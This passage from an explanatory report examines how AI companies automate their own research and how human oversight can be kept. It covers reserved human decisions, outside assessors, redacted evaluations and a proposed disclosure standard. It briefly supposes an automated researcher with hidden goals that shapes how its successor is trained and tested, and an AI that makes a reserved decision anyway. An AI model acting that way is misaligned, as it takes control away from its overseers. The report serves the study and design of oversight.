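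A doubling is much less than the larger factors in the table. If AI does its part 50 times faster and the whole process is only twice as fast, about half of the original process must still run at its old speed. Much of that half may be experiments that take days on the company's chips. Suppose such experiments took 48% of the original time, human decisions 2%, and work that AI has sped up the other 50%. Handing the human decisions to AI would then raise the speed of the whole process from 1.96 to 2.04 times the original, a gain of 4%. As long as chips cause most of the delay, a company can keep its reserved decisions and lose little speed.

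That protection may not last. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Researchers also disagree about how faster staff affect overall progress. Anthropic once estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this estimate and guesses that progress would double once labour was about five times as fast. If agents also find ways to use fewer or shorter experiments, human decisions will take up a larger share of the remaining time.

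The pressure also depends on when people decide. Executives can read the evidence during a training run and then need only an hour at the end to decide. The mandatory wait that Amodei has proposed before a new model is allowed to help build the next one would also give people time to decide without adding further delay. Reserved decisions are most at risk when they are frequent and all other work has to stop for them.

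### Law, liability and outside assessors

Organisations keep human steps that slow them down if somebody outside can require them to. Nolla Health can't reduce its physicians' checks on acne prescriptions until Utah approves the next stage in writing. A union protected the jobs of New York's subway conductors, but this is weaker evidence because the subway has no rival running faster trains on the same lines.

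AI research has few such rules. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish information about safety, but Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws mostly don't require them to disclose how much of their research they have delegated to AI. Two bills before the US Congress would give cabinet secretaries emergency powers over dangerous AI. If the bills passed, some decisions to stop an AI system would rest with people who don't gain from winning the race.

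The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own rule about who decides, but they don't reserve any decisions for people.

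Some assessors already work inside AI companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. They publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

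Competition limits what outsiders can publish as well as what companies do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic explained that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. Pistillo and colleagues add that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that this check was dropped partway through the assessment.

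The evaluators also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, read the published findings and thought the company had already passed it.

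METR's estimates range from well below a doubling to well above it, so an honest reader could reach either conclusion. A company that sets its own threshold, measures its own progress and would be slowed by admitting it has crossed the threshold has an incentive to choose the later date. Outside assessors can't make it choose the earlier date, but they can make its choice public. Investors can also sue over false statements in the documents a company files before selling shares, which gives it another reason to describe its position accurately.

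A rule is more effective when it binds every competitor, because obeying it then puts no one at a disadvantage. If all the leading companies keep 10% of the work for people, they all run 8.5 times faster and none falls behind. If one secretly cuts its human share to 2%, it moves three times as fast as the others. The rule therefore needs a way to detect companies that have dropped the human steps.

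### What companies could disclose

Pistillo and colleagues propose that CAISSI, a US centre for AI standards, quickly set up a task force to write a common standard for reporting. Companies would report either to the government or publicly in safety reports, and government or independent assessors would check their claims. The table lists the proposed disclosures.

| Subject | What a company would disclose |
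|---|---|
| Review | Share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and people |
| Review | Time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix |
| Direction-setting | Level of automation for each type of research task, and any line of research in which AI leads every task |
| Direction-setting | Computing power that agents may use as they choose, and their access to training runs and safety tests |
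| Authorisation | Decisions that only a human may authorise |
| Authorisation | Share of planted flawed proposals that people override |
| Authorisation | Any case in which an AI made a reserved decision anyway |

Companies need to break down the automation levels by line of research, because an average can hide a line that people no longer closely direct. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. If those 26 are spread evenly, people closely direct most of the work in every line. But AI could also lead all the tasks in two lines and six tasks elsewhere. The company would report 26% in both cases, even though in the second case nobody closely directs any work in two of the lines. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report automation levels.

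Part of the proposal draws on an October 2026 RAND paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues. They treat an agent's autonomy as one factor in how much oversight it needs. Pistillo and colleagues, also citing RAND, pair autonomy with permissions, because an agent that chooses its own experiments can do little without the means to run them. They contrast an agent that speeds up code on AI chips with an automated researcher that designs new kinds of model and helps align their successors. If the automated researcher had hidden goals, it could affect both how people train the next model and how they test it.

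Access to computing power may be the most useful permission to limit. Pistillo and colleagues cite an interview with the AI researcher Noam Brown for the estimate that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than companies do today. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers computing power among the easiest parts of AI research to verify. Large training runs are also relatively rare and take a long time, so asking a person to authorise each one causes little delay. Competition is therefore less likely to make organisations give up this decision than one that people must make every hour.

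Apollo Research could benefit from the proposal, since it is one of the assessors that companies might hire to check their reports. The disclosures would still be useful to others, but a company could technically comply by listing only decisions that seldom arise. It could also keep the decision to release a model while agents chose the safety tests, ran them and wrote the summary. To detect this, an assessor would have to ask both who signed each reserved decision and who prepared the evidence for it.
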